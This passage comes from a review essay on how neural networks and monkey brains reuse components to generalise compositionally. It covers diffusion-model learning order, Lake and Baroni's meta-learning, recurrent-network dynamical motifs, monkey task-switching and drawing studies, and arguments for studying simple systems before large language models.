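Later studies used similar setups to find out what determines the order. *Emergence of Hidden Capabilities* (Park, Okawa and colleagues, 2024) showed that models learn an attribute sooner if it changes the image more. For example, increasing the contrast between red and blue made them learn colour faster. *Swing-by Dynamics in Concept Learning and Compositional Generalization* (Yang, Park and colleagues, 2024) derived a similar result for a much simpler network that only has to copy its input. With two attributes, the network learns each one at a rate proportional to σ² + μ²/2, where μ is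 the strength of the attribute's signal and σ² is its variance in the data. If one signal is twice as strong as the other and both variances are small, the network learns the stronger one about four times as fast.

Yang and colleagues also found that progress can reverse in deeper networks. The output for an unseen combination first moved towards the right answer, then back towards a training example, and only later reached the right answer. They predicted this from the mathematics of a two-layer network and confirmed it in a diffusion model. A researcher who stops training during the reversal could conclude that the network can't compose.

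The order of learning also depends on how complex the rules are. *The Physics of Data and Tasks* (2025) reports that diffusion models learned an artificial grammar one level at a time and needed more data for the deeper levels. Ren found that networks learned simpler assignments of codes to objects faster, which favours compositional codes.

A network may also be able to produce an unseen combination before it does so in response to ordinary requests. Park and colleagues trained models on three of the four combinations of two sizes and two colours, then asked for the fourth, a small blue circle. Ordinary requests began to work after about 8,000 training steps in some runs and never worked in others. But after about 6,000 steps, all five runs produced the right object if the researchers exaggerated the colour in the request or adjusted the model's internal activity. So an ordinary test can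 underestimate what a network has learned. However, the researchers knew which attribute to exaggerate, and a user who didn't would still get the wrong picture.

Incomplete labels also slowed learning. Park and colleagues removed the word "red" from some of the labels for red triangles, then asked the model for a blue triangle, which was not in the training set. As they removed the word from more labels, the triangle it generated changed from blue to purple to red. Because the colour was often missing from the label, the model came to treat redness as part of being a triangle.

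### Training objective

In the experiments described so far, each network learned one set of components, which stayed the same throughout training. In *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network*, Lake and Baroni (2023) instead trained a network directly on composition. They gave a transformer with 1.4 million parameters 100,000 small tasks called episodes, each with its own randomly generated language. In an episode, the network received up to 14 instructions with their correct outputs, and had to work out the outputs for up to ten new instructions. Word meanings changed from one episode to the next, so the network had to work them out from the examples and combine them, rather than store them in its weights.

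Lake and Baroni then gave the network and 25 people the same new language. In one version, "dax", "wif" and "lug" stood for red, green and blue circles. "Fep" meant repeating the previous colour three times, and "kiki" meant swapping the phrases on either side of it, so "dax kiki lug" meant a blue circle followed by a red one. People gave exactly the right answer 80.7% of the time. The most systematic of ten trained networks scored 82.4% when the researchers sampled its answers according to their probabilities, and 100% when they took its most probable answer.

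The network matched people closely partly because Lake and Baroni included human-like mistakes in its training answers, at about the rate people made them. A network trained only on correct answers was worse at predicting what people would say. A symbolic program with the same human biases built in predicted people's answers on this task about as well as the original network did. The network's perfect score is better evidence that it could compose, although Woydt and colleagues later found languages on which a network of this kind did poorly.

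The method also worked on SCAN and COGS, where the researchers created episodes by swapping the meanings of words. The table shows the error rate of the same type of transformer with and without this practice.

| Test | Ordinary training | Practice in composing |
|---|---|---|
| SCAN, "jump" in longer commands | 99.27% | 0.22% |
| SCAN, "around right" | 51.13% | 0.04% |
| SCAN, "opposite right" | 100% | 0.06% |
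| COGS, familiar structures with new uses of words | 6.08% | 0.87% |

On SCAN's length test and the three COGS tests with new sentence structures, the network that had practised composing got every answer wrong. Swapping words had taught it to use a new word in a familiar structure but gave it no practice with new structures. Lake and Baroni conclude that the method works when a new episode resembles the practised ones, even if the individual questions are new. Whoever creates the practice episodes therefore has to know in advance what kind of generalisation the network will need.

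The form of the output can matter too. Farid, Sahay and colleagues (2025), in *What Drives Compositional Generalization in Visual Generative Models?*, trained several image generators on four of the eight combinations of three attributes. MaskGIT, which builds an image by filling in missing codes from a fixed list, did poorly on unseen combinations. A diffusion model, which predicts continuous values, did well on them. So did a model that fills in missing pieces with continuous values, so filling in pieces was not the cause of MaskGIT's poor performance. When the researchers changed MaskGIT's output from a choice of codes to a continuous distribution, its performance improved substantially.

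Farid and colleagues point out that codes have no natural distances. If the correct code is 17, 18 is just as wrong as 400, whereas a continuous prediction can be nearly right. Training MaskGIT to also predict continuous internal vectors recovered some of the missing ability. But even the diffusion model usually failed on some unseen combinations when the researchers dropped each attribute from the labels 10% of the time, which agrees with Park and colleagues' results on incomplete labels.

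### Apparent conflicts

Redhardt and colleagues scaled the data by adding new combinations of modules, and conclude that this helps. Uselis and colleagues conclude that scaling doesn't help, but they added only images of the same combinations. Both sets of results suggest that the number of different combinations matters more than the number of examples.

Studies also seem to differ on how many combinations a network must be trained on. Uselis and colleagues' networks needed more than 75% of them to perform very well. By contrast, Tanaka, in *Natural Science of Artificial Intelligence for Trustworthy and Energy-Efficient AI*, describes transformers that learned to apply five functions in a row, with five options at each step. They generalised to all 3,125 sequences after training on 50 to 100 of them, or 2–3%.

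The gap shrinks if we count how often each component occurs. In 50 random sequences, each option appears about ten times at each step, each time with a different set of partners. In a grid of ten colours and ten shapes, 75% coverage means each colour appears with seven or eight shapes. The percentages differ so much mainly because longer sequences have far more possible combinations.

The tasks also differ in whether the components are labelled. Tanaka's transformers received the name of each function, while Uselis and colleagues' networks had to find the attributes in an image. Labels probably make the problem easier, but they aren't essential, because Redhardt and colleagues' student networks also succeeded when they received only examples of the task.

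The two studies of decoding also seem to conflict, because they trained their decoders differently. Redhardt and colleagues found that being able to decode the components was closely associated with success on unseen combinations. Uselis and colleagues found that decoding was already perfect when networks still got 20–40% of unseen combinations wrong. Uselis and colleagues trained their decoders on every combination, including those the network had never seen. Redhardt and colleagues trained theirs only on the network's training tasks and tested it on the others, so their decoder had to generalise too, as in the cross-condition test that neuroscientists use.

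Networks with discrete outputs can compose, even though MaskGIT failed to. Lake and Baroni's network and Tanaka's transformers compose, and they also choose from fixed lists of symbols. Each output symbol in Lake and Baroni's language is a single colour, so the symbols match the components of the task. But each of MaskGIT's codes stands for part of an image and may mix colour, shape and size. An unseen combination may then need codes that the network has never learned to use together.

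## How do recurrent networks and animal brains reuse components?

A component can also be a step of a task, such as remembering a direction until it is time to respond. Brains carry out such steps through activity that changes over time. Neuroscientists often model this with recurrent networks, in which the units' activity at one moment affects their activity at the next. Several of the networks that struggled with SCAN and COGS were also recurrent, but those tests mostly measured the networks' answers rather than how their activity changed over time.

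### Fixed points and motifs

The activity of all the units at one moment is the network's state. Driscoll, Shenoy and Sussillo (2024), in *Flexible multitask computation in recurrent networks utilizes shared dynamical motifs*, studied networks that update their state **h** as follows, leaving out random noise:

**h**ₜ₊₁ = 0.8**h**ₜ + 0.2σ(W**h**ₜ + V**u**ₜ + **b**).

Here **u** is the input, W and V are weights, **b** is a list of constants, and σ is a function that, in most of their networks, keeps activity from becoming negative. With 256 units, the state is a point in a 256-dimensional space, and each update moves it.

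A fixed point is a state that a network's update leaves unchanged. For example, a network with a single unit might keep 80% of its activity at each step and add 2. Starting from 0, its activity goes to 2, 3.6, 4.88 and on towards 10, where it would lose 2 and gain 2 at every step. If a new input makes the unit add 1 instead, the fixed point moves to 5. Changing the input can therefore change how a network behaves without changing its weights.

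Larger networks can have many fixed points. Some attract the state from every direction, while others repel it in at least one direction, which can push it towards one of two choices. A ring of fixed points, called a ring attractor, can store an angle, because the state settles onto the ring but doesn't drift around it.

A dynamical motif is a pattern of movement around fixed points that carries out a computation, such as remembering or categorising. It is a reusable component if the network relies on it in several tasks.

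### Fifteen tasks in one network

Driscoll and colleagues trained each of their networks on 15 tasks. In each task, the network received one or more directions on a circle and had to output a direction.

| Type of task | Number | What the network has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Delayed response | 2 | Wait for a signal, then respond towards the stimulus ("Pro") or away from it ("Anti") |
| Memory | 2 | The same, but the stimulus disappears before the signal |
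| Reaction | 2 | Respond towards or away from the stimulus immediately |
| Decision | 5 | Respond towards the stronger of two stimuli |
| Matching | 4 | Respond only if two stimuli match according to a rule |

Each task had its own input unit, which indicated when the network should perform that task, so the inputs did not show that any two tasks had steps in common. In *Task representations in neural networks trained to perform many cognitive tasks* (2019), Guangyu Robert Yang and colleagues had trained networks on 20 such tasks and found that the units formed clusters. Driscoll and colleagues built on this work to find out what the clusters did.

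They divided each task into periods of constant input and found the fixed points for each period. They then changed the input in small steps from one task's input to another's. If the relevant fixed point moved smoothly and its stability stayed the same, they concluded that the two tasks shared a motif. A sudden jump suggested separate motifs, though they acknowledged that the fixed point might have moved smoothly along a different path between the two inputs.

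The MemoryPro task shows how a motif works. After the stimulus disappears, a ring attractor stores the stimulus's direction. At first the ring lies in dimensions that don't affect the readout, so the network stores the direction without responding. When the signal to respond arrives, the ring rotates into dimensions that the readout uses. A network trained on both MemoryPro and MemoryAnti used the same ring for each. It handled the difference between the tasks earlier, while the stimulus was still visible, by moving towards a different fixed point for each task.

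In the networks with 15 tasks, groups of units were active together in periods that required similar computations. This held across 48 combinations of design settings. Two categorisation tasks shared a pair of fixed points that stored the category, and several tasks that required remembering a direction shared a ring. Networks almost ten times as large, trained without noise, also shared motifs, so a shortage of units doesn't explain the sharing. *Computation-through-Dynamics Toolkit* (2026) later reported the same kind of ring in a newly trained network performing MemoryPro.

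Some tasks shared less. ReactAnti and two of the matching tasks each had a period that resembled no other task's.

### Silencing units and learning a new task

To test whether the network depended on these motifs, Driscoll and colleagues silenced clusters of units by setting their output to zero. Silencing a cluster active during delayed responses impaired performance only on tasks with a delayed response. In MemoryPro, the state still moved to about the right place while the stimulus was visible, but afterwards the ring hardly rotated towards the readout. Silencing a cluster for "Anti" stimuli disrupted MemoryAnti and left MemoryPro almost unchanged.

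This is good causal evidence that tasks depend on shared parts of the network, but it doesn't show that each motif has its own set of units. The boundaries between clusters depended on an arbitrary threshold, and in two of the six examples the researchers silenced a pair of neighbouring clusters together. Networks whose units could take negative values also grouped similar computations, but the groups didn't correspond to individual units.

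Driscoll and colleagues then tested whether a network could use its motifs in a new task. They trained networks on various sets of tasks, froze their weights, and taught the networks MemoryAnti by adjusting only the weights from one new input unit.

| Earlier training | Relevant motifs it provided | Learning MemoryAnti |
|---|---|---|
| All 14 other tasks | "Anti" stimulus and memory | Fast |
| DelayAnti and MemoryPro | "Anti" stimulus and memory | About as fast |
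| DelayPro and MemoryPro | Memory only | Slow and variable |
| None | None | Slow or unsuccessful |

Two well-chosen tasks were therefore about as useful as 14. But the networks still had to practise MemoryAnti, so the experiment shows that they learned a new combination faster, which is a weaker result than performing it correctly without practice. Guangyu Robert Yang and colleagues had found that their networks could perform certain tasks with no further training when given a mixture of other tasks' rule inputs. Driscoll and colleagues say nobody has yet explained why such mixtures work.

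Earlier training helped the networks learn nearly all of the 15 tasks when each was held out in turn. The exceptions included the two matching tasks with unusual motifs, where the networks judge whether two directions are the same or opposite. The networks learned these tasks less well by adjusting one input than by training all their weights.

None of the motifs was a limit cycle, a closed loop that the state travels around repeatedly. Limit cycles are important for precisely timed responses, which these tasks didn't require. Driscoll and colleagues also expect their method to work less well on tasks with complex output patterns or constantly changing inputs. The set of motifs they found thus depends on the tasks they chose.

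### Deciding what to compute

In Driscoll and colleagues' networks, reuse emerged from training. Shan, Minni and Duncker (2025), in *Separating the what and how of compositional computation to enable reuse*, built it into the design. Their "what" system infers which step of a task is under way, and their "how" system is a recurrent network that carries out the step. Each step *z* has its own small set of recurrent weights, and the network combines them according to the probability *p*ₜ(*z*) that the step is under way at time *t*:

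W(*t*) = Σ_z *p*ₜ(*z*) U_z V_zᵀ.

The product U_z V_zᵀ is a low-rank matrix, so it affects activity along only a few independent directions. If the "what" system assigns a probability of 1 to the step "respond away from the remembered direction", the network uses only the weights for that step.

The "what" system learns the steps one trial at a time and adds new ones when it encounters something unfamiliar. This let the model learn six tasks one after another without forgetting the earlier ones. An ordinary recurrent network with about twice as many trainable weights quickly forgot earlier tasks.

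To test it on a new task, Shan and colleagues first trained the model on three tasks:

| Task | Delay after the stimulus disappears | Response |
|---|---|---|
| M'Pro | No | Towards the remembered direction |
| M'Anti | No | Away from the remembered direction |
| MemoryPro | Yes | Towards the remembered direction |
| MemoryAnti (new) | Yes | Away from the remembered direction |

This has the same form as the shop example with three known prices and one unknown. The researchers froze the recurrent network and let only the "what" system learn. This method reached about 83% accuracy within 40 trials, while three other training methods, which could adjust the whole model, reached 53–64% after 512 trials.

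The comparison favours Shan and colleagues' model because its design suits the problem. The model had already learned every step of MemoryAnti, so it had to learn only their order, and it received a label identifying the task. Shan and colleagues also acknowledge that a task can be divided into steps in more than one way. Their model uses separate components for responding towards a remembered direction and responding away from it, whereas Driscoll and colleagues' network reversed the direction earlier and then used one ring for both responses.

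### Composing arm movements

A memory task requires the network to hold its state still, whereas a movement requires the state to keep changing. The neuroscientist Kanaka Rajan raised a related concern in The Transmitter's *Neural-network analysis posits how brains build skills*, where she called recurrent networks "disembodied bags of neurons" and asked whether one could run a robot. According to *Embodied sensorimotor control* (2025), hardly any models learned several movements.

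In *Multitasking Recurrent Networks Utilize Compositional Strategies for Control of Movement*, Lazzari and Saxena (2025) trained a recurrent network to control a simulated arm with two segments and six muscles. The network learned ten movements, including straight reaches, arcs in both directions and wavy paths. Five of them went out to a target, and the other five also came back.

Lazzari and Saxena found two forms of composition in a recurrent network trained to produce movements. The network organised movements by their shape and direction of rotation, and it also joined outward and return motions into longer movements. Activity for different movements occupied a shared set of dimensions, while activity for different stages of a movement occupied separate ones. When they changed only its input weights, the network learned movements that had been held out of training. It could also produce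 some target movements from a mixture of existing rule inputs. In both cases, activity during the new movements stayed within the range of patterns the network had already developed.

A rule input told this network which movement to make, so the researchers had already supplied part of the organisation. *Learning Options for Compositional Motor Control with Adapter Banks* (Kumar, Mattar and Duncker, 2026) removed the rule input. Its model watches a demonstration and chooses two small add-on networks, called adapters, to modify a shared network, one for the outward motion and one for the return. After training only on five complete movements, the model used a separate adapter for each outward motion but shared two adapters across the five returns.

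Kumar and colleagues then tested the model on a new movement with two loops, like two petals. They froze the model and trained only a controller that mixed the adapters. Its error was about one-seventh that of a network with a rule input. As with MemoryAnti, this approach required training on the new movement. The researchers had also divided each training movement into two parts in advance, with different adapters for each part.

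### Monkeys switching between tasks

Researchers can't read a monkey's connection weights, so they look for reuse in recorded activity. Tafazoli, Bouchacourt and colleagues (2025), in *Building compositional tasks with shared neural subspaces*, trained two monkeys on three tasks designed to overlap. In each task, a monkey saw a coloured shape and responded by looking at one of four corners.

| Task | Relevant feature | Correct eye movements |
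|---|---|---|
| S1 | Shape | "Bunny" to the upper left, "tee" to the lower right |
| C1 | Colour | Green to the upper left, red to the lower right |
| C2 | Colour | Green to the lower left, red to the upper right |

C1 uses the same feature as C2 and the same pair of corners as S1. The task changed without warning once a monkey was performing well enough, and the relevant pair of corners always changed with it. The monkeys could therefore recognise C2 quickly and were 85% correct by the 15th trial, but they had to work out by trial and error whether they were in S1 or C1. Between the 15th and 75th trials, accuracy rose from 47% to 71% in S1 and from 62% to 77% in C1.

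The researchers recorded 1,081 neurons in five brain areas. They looked for subspaces, meaning sets of directions in the space of possible activity patterns, that represented a feature in more than one task. To do this, they trained a decoder to identify colour during C2 and tested it during C1, much as in the cross-condition test described earlier. In the lateral prefrontal cortex, a colour decoder trained on either task also worked on the other. A decoder for the monkey's response also generalised between S1 and C1.

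Red required a movement to the upper right in one colour task and the lower right in the other, so the shared rightward direction might have helped the colour decoder. Tafazoli and colleagues ran further controls for movement and concluded that the shared signal reflected colour. The timing supports their conclusion, because in C1 the shared colour signal appeared about 63 milliseconds before the shared response signal.

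They also traced how activity passed from one subspace to the other. In C1, trials with a stronger signal in the colour subspace tended to have a stronger signal shortly afterwards in the C1 response subspace, but not in the C2 response subspace. In C2, the colour signal predicted the C2 responses instead. So the same representation of colour led to different actions depending on the task.

The strength of the signals also changed as the monkeys worked out which task they were doing. When a C1 block came after a block of S1 and then one of C2, the colour decoder's accuracy rose from 64% to 69%, while accuracy for shape fell from 53% to 49%. These changes are small, but they match the change in the monkeys' behaviour.

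In three of the other four areas, colour decoders carried over only weakly and after a delay. In the striatum, part of the basal ganglia, they didn't carry over significantly. The response signal carried over in all five areas. These results fit O'Reilly and colleagues' view that areas differ in how much they reuse components, but don't test their ordering of the areas.

The main limitation is that the monkeys had practised all three tasks, including C1, for months, so the study shows shared representations but does not test an unseen combination. The review *Cognitive Control* describes experiments in which people followed new combinations of familiar rules correctly on the first trial. Decoders trained on their prefrontal activity during familiar combinations also worked on the new ones.

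### Monkeys combining strokes

Tian, Garzón Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Neural representation of action symbols in primate frontal cortex*, tested monkeys on new combinations. Two macaques learned to trace simple shapes on a touchscreen, using one finger stroke per shape. The researchers didn't teach them where to start or which direction to go, so each monkey developed its own way of drawing each shape. These habits make a monkey's strokes recognisable in a later drawing.

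Tian and colleagues first checked whether the strokes behaved like distinct units. The monkeys used much the same stroke when a shape changed size or position. When they saw a figure partway between a U and a circle, they tended to draw one or the other. For the most ambiguous figure, the same monkey drew a U on some trials and a circle on others.

The main test used complex figures, called characters, that the monkeys had never seen. The researchers compared each stroke with several sets of learned strokes:

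| Set of strokes | Share of strokes in new characters that matched |
|---|---|
| The monkey's own | Over 74% |
| The other monkey's | Under 21% |
| Artificial strokes that mixed halves of the monkey's own | Under 43% |

A monkey that only traced the lines would have no reason to match its own strokes so much more often than the other monkey's. However, training encouraged the monkeys to divide characters into parts. On practice characters, part of their reward depended on using about as many strokes as shapes and lining the strokes up with the shapes. The researchers dropped these criteria for new characters, but the habit could have carried over. The study is therefore better evidence that trained monkeys can recombine strokes than that monkeys would do so spontaneously.

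The researchers recorded activity in eight areas of the frontal cortex, with about 48 recording units per area in each monkey (a unit is one neuron or a few together). The ventral premotor cortex, which helps to plan hand movements, stood out in three ways:

- **Position and size.** Before the monkey moved, activity there depended on the planned stroke and hardly at all on where the shape was or how large it was. A decoder trained on shapes in one position worked in others.
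- **Categories.** When the monkey saw an ambiguous figure, activity moved towards one of two patterns, depending on which stroke the monkey was about to draw.
- **Recombination.** Activity just before a stroke was similar whether the monkey was drawing a single shape or part of a character.

By contrast, activity in one part of the prefrontal cortex mostly reflected position. Activity in the presupplementary motor area, which is involved in sequencing, changed when a stroke was part of a character. The primary motor cortex represented the finger's speed and direction in general, while the ventral premotor cortex did not.

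Schenkman (2026) reports in *Cortical area remixes macaques' knowledge blocks to solve new problems* that the location surprised the neuroscientist Charlie Wilson, because earlier studies had linked abstract rules to the prefrontal cortex. Tian and colleagues suggest that the task explains the difference. Most studies of abstract rules, including the one by Tafazoli and colleagues, use a simple movement to report a choice, whereas in drawing the monkey has to get the movement itself right. If so, the two monkey studies don't conflict, and the brain may not keep all its components in a single area.

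### How far the parallel goes

Both the networks and the monkeys used similar activity for steps that tasks shared. This resemblance comes partly from the tasks themselves, which researchers in the task-switching studies built from overlapping steps. Driscoll and colleagues suspect that their networks became modular because the tasks were modular. A brain and a network could both learn that structure and otherwise have little in common.

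Artificial networks can reuse steps in different ways. Driscoll and colleagues' network and Shan and colleagues' model can both perform MemoryAnti, but they divide it into different components. The arrangement of fixed points also varied among Driscoll and colleagues' networks. If we knew only that a brain used some of the same activity in MemoryPro and MemoryAnti, we couldn't tell which of these solutions it resembled, if any.

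The evidence from brains is also of a different kind. Driscoll and colleagues knew every weight in their networks, so they could calculate the fixed points and silence units. The two monkey studies found shared activity patterns, but they didn't locate fixed points or interfere with the neurons to test which tasks depended on them. A decoder trained on one task can work on another even if the circuits producing the activity work quite differently. The networks also learned by a method that Driscoll and colleagues acknowledge is not biological.

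Researchers could compare brains and networks more directly by suppressing the activity pattern for one stroke. If that disrupted the stroke in every character and left other strokes intact, the parallel with the silenced clusters would be much closer. According to The Transmitter, Driscoll plans to test whether the order in which mice learn tasks affects how quickly they learn later ones. The neuroscientist Mac Shine told the outlet that a mouse's solution will probably be far more complicated than a simple recurrent network's.

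Most of these tasks also use relatively simple combination rules. Switching between S1 and C1 requires the monkey to use context to decide which feature matters, and drawing a character requires several strokes in sequence. Neither requires anything like working out who loves whom or embedding one phrase in a larger one.

*Neural representation of action grammar structure in primate frontal cortex* (2026), a further study by the drawing team, describes a somewhat higher degree of compositionality. Macaques learned to draw all the copies of one shape, then all those of a second, then all those of a third. They followed this order on the first trial of new problems, including harder ones. The researchers call the rule a hierarchical grammar because each run of repeated shapes forms a group within the sequence. But a monkey can follow it by keeping track of the current shape and whether any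 copies remain, which is much simpler than understanding "the dog that Mary loves". Tian and colleagues also caution that animal behaviour that seems symbolic may lack the higher-order relations and recursive syntax of human language.

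## Why study simple systems first?

Nearly all the networks described so far are tiny compared with a large language model, and their tasks are artificial. Researchers have given various reasons for working this way. The argument as a whole has no single author, but put together, the reasons amount to this:

1. Researchers know the components, because they chose them.
2. They know which combinations are missing from the training data.
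3. They can test every combination.
4. They can repeat experiments cheaply and change one condition at a time.
5. They can solve some cases exactly.
6. The mechanisms they find also matter in larger systems.

Therefore, studying simple systems is the most tractable route to understanding composition in large models.

The first five premises make simple systems easy to study. Without the sixth, we could not apply what we learn about simple systems to large models.

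### What control makes possible

If objects have four attributes with ten possible values each, there are 10,000 objects, and a computer can quickly test a small network on all of them. A vocabulary of 10,000 words allows 10⁸⁰ strings of twenty words. Most of these are nonsense, but even if only ten words could sensibly follow each word, 10²³ strings would remain. Any test of a language model therefore covers only a tiny fraction of the sensible strings and may miss the combinations on which the model fails.

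In a small task, we can check the training set to see whether a combination is new, but developers rarely publish the full training data of a large model. *A Survey on Compositional Learning of AI Models* concludes that high test scores are no longer evidence of compositional generalisation in these models, because the test items may have been in the training data. An and Du trained small transformers from scratch to avoid this problem.

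Webb and Ramapuram (2026), in *A Small-Scale System for Autoregressive Program Synthesis Enabling Controlled Experimentation*, show how unknown training data can make an experiment hard to interpret. They trained a transformer called Cadmus, for less than $200, to complete programs in an invented language of 65 instructions. On simple comparisons of numbers, Cadmus was 100% accurate and GPT-5, a large model from 2025, was 95%. The researchers then gave the symbols new meanings, so that "9", for example, stood for 6. GPT-5 could no longer do the task, even though the instructions it was given defined every symbol.

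Webb and Ramapuram conclude that GPT-5 relied on the symbols' usual meanings. If so, a large model might fail on an unfamiliar combination because of what it already knows, even if it can combine the parts. Cadmus's failures were easier to interpret because the researchers knew exactly what range of numbers it had been trained on. It was only 46% accurate at recognising that two numbers outside that range were equal.

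Control also lets researchers change one condition without changing the others. *Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning* (2026) explains that we can measure when a model learns each word of a natural text, but we can't easily change the text's hidden difficulty while keeping the rest of the training fixed. The researchers therefore used Mano, an arithmetic task that Allen-Zhu (2025) introduced in *Physics of Language Models*. To work out (*a* × *b*) + (*c* − *d*), a network has to use the results of earlier steps as inputs to a later one, as in the highest degree of the ladder of combination rules. The researchers changed only the difficulty, by varying how often long expressions occurred.

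Experiments on simple systems take far less computing time. In a later part of *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu (2026) estimates that one training run on tasks like Mano takes 10 to 128 hours on a single graphics chip. Training a model with 8 billion parameters on a trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) takes about 40,000 hours on a faster chip and costs roughly $100,000. At that price, Allen-Zhu tried two or three learning rates for each large model but didn't repeat runs with different random seeds.

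Training many networks matters because whether a network learns to compose can depend on luck. Only 0.75% of Liška and colleagues' networks did very well on new items. Someone who trained just ten would have had a 93% chance of seeing no successes, and might have concluded that the design couldn't compose.

Finally, some systems are simple enough to prove results about, such as the kernel models that can only add up values when given an unseen pair.

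### Programmes modelled on physics

Physicists often begin with a problem they can solve completely, such as a weight on a spring or a hydrogen atom, and use it to build intuition about harder ones. In *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) want to study neural networks in the same way and call the resulting field "learning mechanics". In their view, the main obstacle is complexity. Researchers can record every weight and every unit's activity, but a great many of them interact at once.

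Linear networks and kernel models are their main examples of solvable settings. They acknowledge that kernel models, whose features are fixed, often overestimate how much data a real network needs. The solvable models that do learn features each capture only part of feature learning, and nobody has unified them.

Large networks can be simpler to analyse than small ones. In an interview with Imbue, the AI company that funds his work, Simon said that one can say very little about a network ten units wide, just as one can say little about a glass of water with 100 molecules. With very many molecules or units, the details average out, which is why the kernel theory applies to very wide networks. Simon and colleagues expect a theory of realistic networks to break down in many small, handcrafted cases. Their programme is therefore a good argument for starting with simple mathematics, but a weaker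 one for starting with small networks.

Allen-Zhu compares synthetic tasks to the frictionless planes of physics, which remove whatever obscures the basic principles. The programme divides intelligence into skills that are "ideally atomic", such as following a chain of links or storing facts, and designs a task for each. *Physics of Language Models*, an ICML tutorial on the programme, describes the goal as finding laws that hold for all large language models, not just one version.

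The Simons Foundation also supports this kind of work through a collaboration of 17 researchers, led by the physicist and neuroscientist Surya Ganguli, that studies AI as a complex physical system. The foundation's collaborations receive up to $2 million a year for an initial four years. One member, Maissam Barkeshli, works on synthetic data with adjustable complexity. The talk *Towards a Science of AI* (Barkeshli, 2026) presents such data as a way to gain insight into modern systems. All these programmes aim to explain learning in general, so composition is only part of what they study.

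### The step to larger systems

If systems lie on a continuum of complexity, it is plausible but not guaranteed that a mechanism found at one end also operates at the other. Animals come in a continuous range of sizes, yet an ant's legs would give way if we scaled it up enough. Making the ant ten times as long would multiply its weight by 1,000 but the cross-section of its legs by only 100.

Simon similarly argues that engineers can learn from a scale model of a bridge only if they know how the strength of materials changes with size. Researchers have worked out such a rule for the learning rate of neural networks. The best rate normally falls as a network gets wider, but Simon and colleagues describe a way of scaling the settings that keeps it nearly constant, so engineers can tune the rate on a small network and reuse it in a large one. Researchers have no comparable rule for mechanisms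 of composition.

Research on attention heads, the parts of a transformer that bring in information from earlier words, shows how a mechanism's importance can change with scale. An induction head finds an earlier occurrence of the current word and predicts the word that followed it. For example, if "Granny Smith" appeared earlier in a text, it predicts "Smith" after "Granny". Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) proposed in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* that these heads are the main way language models use earlier text to improve their predictions.

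They had strong causal evidence for the smallest models, where removing the heads greatly reduced this ability. Their evidence for large models was mostly correlational. Many measurements changed smoothly from small models to large ones, so they argued that the simplest explanation was that the mechanism stayed the same. They described the overall case as circumstantial.

In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, Yin and Steinhardt (2025) tested 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters on prompts with ten worked examples of a task. They compared induction heads with function-vector heads, which carry a compact representation of the whole task. In the smallest model, the two kinds mattered about equally. In models with over a billion parameters, removing function-vector heads did far more damage than removing induction heads. Removing induction heads while keeping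 the main function-vector heads did about as little damage as removing random heads.

Yin and Steinhardt attribute most of their disagreement with the earlier work to a different measure of learning from context, so scale is only part of the explanation. They also found that many function-vector heads were induction heads earlier in training. Induction heads, the mechanism from small models, may therefore help large models develop the function-vector heads they later rely on. Even so, assuming that induction heads remain equally important in large models would give a wrong account of how those models learn from examples.

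Some researchers study simple systems without relying on the premise about larger ones. An and Du say they wanted to isolate structure in small transformers, and they don't claim that their results immediately scale up. On composition, *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* (2026) reports symbolic structure in both small networks and large language models. The next section examines this kind of evidence.

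### Objections and replies

Some behaviour may appear only at scale. *Toward a Science of Intelligence* (Ganguli, 2026) cites the physicist Philip Anderson's essay "More Is Different", on how large numbers of simple elements acquire surprising new properties. For example, water is wet although no single molecule is. Ganguli sees this as a reason to apply physics to AI, because physicists have tools for such systems. But it is also a reason to doubt that we can learn what billions of units do by studying a few.

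New behaviour can appear in very small systems too. *Algebraic Emergence of Effective Theories in Canonical Recurrent Motifs* (Dehghani, 2026) modelled two common brain circuits, one that adjusts the overall level of activity and one that selects a winner between two groups of neurons. The models had only four and eight states, so Dehghani could list every transformation that any sequence of inputs could produce. When the winner controlled the level of activity, some input sequences made the two circuits alternate between states together, which didn't happen when the circuits ran side by side without a connection. Complete knowledge of each circuit therefore wouldn't have been enough to predict the behaviour of the pair, but the pair was still simple enough to analyse exactly.

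Another reply is that some abilities may seem to need a large model only because ordinary text contains few good examples of them. Allen-Zhu told models the birth years of three people, stated that three others were each born in the same year as one of the first three, and asked when one of the others was born. Guessing would be right 33% of the time, and only the transformers with 8 billion parameters did clearly better, at about 50%. These models had to answer without writing out any reasoning and were far weaker than today's leading models. Yet a transformer with under 100 million parameters and an added step that mixes neighbouring words learned to follow chains of links almost perfectly when its training data contained plenty of them. We therefore shouldn't assume that an ability needs scale just because small models trained on web text lack it, though this result doesn't show that every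 ability can appear in a small network.

A second objection is that designers build their own idea of a component into the task. Allen-Zhu, for example, left out the ability to handle inputs longer than those in training, because results on it are unstable. He also left out arithmetic with large numbers, because a model can use a calculator. These decisions are reasonable, but another researcher might have divided intelligence differently. Russin and colleagues add that networks may find different solutions from the ones researchers devise.

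The best reply is that a network doesn't have to use the designer's components, and in a simple system we can check whether it does. The recurrent networks that learned MemoryAnti, for example, divided the task in different ways. We can also change the components and repeat the experiment, as Kharitonov and Baroni did when they replaced two attributes with their sum and difference. This reply is less convincing for natural language, where we don't have a complete list of components to try.

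A network may also learn a solution from artificial data that it wouldn't learn from natural data. Simon and colleagues acknowledge that much of the classical theory relied on highly simplified data, which left a gap between its predictions and practice. Similarly, training on Allen-Zhu's chains of links shows how well a network can learn the skill from many clear examples, but not whether it would learn it from ordinary text.

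Allen-Zhu replies that developers keep improving their training data, so results from clean data may predict how future models will behave. That is reasonable only if developers do add such examples. With adjustable data like Barkeshli's, researchers could also add features of natural data one at a time and check whether the network's solution changes.

### Studying large models directly

*Toward Compositional Behavior in Neural Models* (McCurdy, Soulos and colleagues, 2024) surveyed researchers who worked on compositional behaviour. They broadly agreed on a definition and doubted that scale alone would be enough, but disagreed about what to do next.

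The main alternative to starting with simple systems is mechanistic interpretability, which tries to identify what the parts of a trained network do. Its advantage is that researchers can directly study the models that have the ability they want to explain, so they don't need to assume that findings from smaller models carry over. Olsson and colleagues studied small models too, but their ultimate goal was to reverse-engineer the most advanced language models. Direct study can also provide causal evidence. *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* reports that altering networks' representations changed their behaviour in the expected way.

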